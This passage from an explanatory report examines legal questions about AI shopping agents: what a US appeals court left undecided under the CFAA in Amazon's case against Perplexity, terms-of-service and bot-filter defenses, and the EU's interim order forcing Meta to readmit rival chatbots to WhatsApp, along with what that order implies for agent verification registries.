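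### What the court left undecided

The court interpreted one word in two statutes, using the facts in the companies' filings, and stressed that it was not creating "a new legal regime" for AI agents. It did not rule on whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways for the assistant's actions, and other federal appeals courts do not have to follow its decision.

The appeals court also did not decide whose permission counts, because it found no access by Perplexity. Chesney had held that a customer's consent was not enough without Amazon's. The issue could matter a great deal to a company whose agent does enter a website's computers. Under the Power Ventures decision, the company may be liable if it continues after the website tells it to stop, even if its users have consented.

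Cooley notes that a court might find that a company had accessed a website if the company's servers communicated directly with the site, or if the company had greater control over its agent. An agent that runs on its operator's own servers is the obvious candidate for such a finding, and the table compares it with an agent like Comet's.

| | Assistant in the user's browser | Agent on the operator's servers |
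|---|---|---|
| What contacts the website? | The user's browser | The operator's servers |
| Who accesses the website under the CFAA? | The user, on the facts of this case | Undecided, but possibly the operator |
| Can the operator keep the signing key to itself? | Only by signing for software on a computer it doesn't control | Yes |
| Can a website recognize an agent that hides? | With difficulty | Sometimes, from its network address |

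The ruling therefore most protects the agents that websites find hardest to recognize. A lab that runs an agent on its own servers and signs every request could face more legal risk than a company whose unsigned assistant works inside its users' browsers. The law firm Ropes & Gray already advises developers that their CFAA risk is lower if the user's device remains the point of contact with the website. Developers who follow this advice will build agents whose signatures are harder to secure.

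The court's reasoning could also be harder to apply to agents that act more independently. A person who asks for a particular pair of boots and watches the assistant find them is plainly using a tool. That would be harder to say of someone who told an agent a year ago to replace household goods as they wear out and has forgotten about it. Smith expected the law to change as the technology does.

### Contracts and filters

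The court said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. A shop can ban customers from using agents, or allow only agents that identify themselves, and it can close the accounts of customers who break these rules.

Contract claims have worked for a website before. The analytics company hiQ copied public profiles from LinkedIn, and the Ninth Circuit found that this probably did not violate the CFAA. The trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by copying data and using fake profiles. The case ended in a settlement with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban, as Ropes & Gray recounts.

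A similar claim against the maker of an agent might be harder to win because the maker, unlike the customer, may not have agreed to the shop's terms. Ropes & Gray mentions unfair competition and trespass to chattels (interfering with someone else's property) as other possible claims. The shop could act against the customer instead, but then it would be punishing people who were trying to buy something.

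It would also have to know that they had used an agent. The ruling may therefore increase demand for services that detect and verify agents, though this is an inference. A website that can't rely on the CFAA to stop an agent has more reason to block it with software. Amazon can pay its own engineers to write that software, but a shop with five employees would probably use whatever its CDN provides, including the CDN's list of approved agents.

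So far, the evidence for this is mainly lawyers' advice. Ropes & Gray tells businesses to strengthen their terms of service and treats bot detection, request limits, and rules on the User-Agent header as part of their main defense. In *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?*, The Fashion Law expects companies to rely more on terms of service. Neither shows that websites have changed what they do. AWS was already blocking unsigned AI bots in November 2025, the month Amazon sued, so the ruling can't have started the trend.

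Filters also have trouble with the kind of agent whose developer won in court, one that works inside a customer's own browser. A verification service can confirm an agent's identity if the developer seeks verification, but it can't make Perplexity seek it. Websites that want to exclude such agents may have to test whether a person is present or require proof of what software the device is running. These measures would burden customers who have never used an agent.

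Contracts and verification could also reinforce each other. Suppose a shop's terms allowed customers to use only agents on Visa's list. A customer who used an unlisted agent would then be breaking a contract with the shop, so Visa's approval would affect more than access to payment credentials. No court would have to find Visa's criteria fair. The developer of an unlisted agent would have no contract with the shop to sue over, just as the operator of a small mail server has no contract with Gmail.

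### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

The ruling in Amazon's case did not require Amazon to give anyone access. Competition law can require a company to give access, and the European Commission used it against Meta.

Businesses can connect their own systems to WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, through an interface that Meta provides. An airline might use it to answer passengers' questions. AI companies, including OpenAI with ChatGPT and smaller companies such as Luzia, used it to let people talk to their chatbots in WhatsApp without installing another app. Unlike Comet's assistant, which visits websites, these chatbots answered messages. Meta could easily recognize them, so the dispute was entirely about whether it had to allow them on WhatsApp.

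On October 15, 2025, Meta introduced terms that banned general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp's business interface but still let businesses use AI to serve their own customers. When the ban took full effect on January 15, 2026, Meta AI was the only general-purpose assistant left on WhatsApp.

Italy's competition authority acted first. It had been investigating since July 2025 whether Meta was abusing its position by building Meta AI into WhatsApp. In November the Italian Competition Authority (2025) added the new terms to the case, and in December it ordered Meta to suspend them. Meta called the order "fundamentally flawed" and said chatbots strained systems it had not designed for them, according to Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025).

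The Commission opened its own investigation that month and warned Meta in February that it might issue an emergency order. In March Meta let the chatbots return for a fee, and in May it offered them a free month, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. The Commission was not satisfied, and Teresa Ribera (2026) said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that the fee was too high for competitors to sustain. She gave no figures, but if a chatbot earned two cents from a conversation and its maker had to pay Meta five, for example, the maker would lose money by offering it on WhatsApp.

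On June 9, 2026, the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days, on the terms that had applied before October 15. To issue such an order before finishing an investigation, the Commission must find an apparent violation and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. It had used this power only once before under the current rules, in 2019. If Meta does not comply, the Commission could fine it up to 10% of a year's turnover and charge it further for each day of delay, according to *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (European Commission, 2026).

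Meta replied that the Commission was letting OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company as calling this "regulatory overreach". Meta's objection about cost is fair, since servers cost money and large AI companies probably don't need a subsidy, but a reasonable charge for heavy use would have answered it. The Commission thought Meta's fee worked as a ban. Ribera also responded to the suspicion that the EU was protecting its own industry by saying that half of the companies that had complained were American.

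In its full decision, published in October, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical strain justified the ban, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Italy had closed its case in June because the Commission had extended the EU case to cover Italy, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Meta*. The order lasts until the Commission finishes its main investigation, or until June 2029 at the latest. Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it on the appeal.

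### Whether gatekeepers must admit agents

The case against Meta depends heavily on the Commission's view that the ban refused access to infrastructure Meta had developed for other companies and previously kept open to them. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* connects this to an earlier case about Android Auto, Google's software for car displays. In that case, the EU's highest court held that a dominant company can break the law by shutting a competitor out of a platform built for outside companies, even if the competitor could survive without the platform.

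That reasoning would be hard to apply to Amazon's shop, which Amazon built for shoppers and sellers and never opened to rival agents. It fits an agent registry better, because a registry is for outside developers. If one company's registry became the only practical way for agents to reach most European websites, and the company removed agents that competed with its own, the Commission could use much the same argument as it did against Meta. It could also examine the price, since under the WhatsApp order an unaffordable fee counts as a refusal.

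However, a verifier would have better defenses than Meta. The Commission would first have to show that the verifier was dominant, and Cloudflare, Visa and Amazon all have competitors. A verifier could also say it had refused an agent for security reasons, which would be true for many agents. Ribera said Meta, by contrast, had given no convincing justification for its policy. Cloudflare could also repeat its argument that website owners have the final say.

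The lone developer in the earlier example would get little help from such a case. Competition authorities protect competition in a market, which the loss of one small agent may not affect. The authorities are also slow by a small company's standards. Nearly eight months passed between Meta's announcement of the ban and the Commission's emergency order, and a developer with no income from an agent might have given up by then. Italy issued an order faster, but it applied only in Italy.

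The emphasis on past openness may also have the unwanted effect of leading cautious companies to approve only a few agents from the beginning. A company that opens its system to competitors and later closes it risks an order like the one against Meta, while a company that never opens its system may be harder to challenge.
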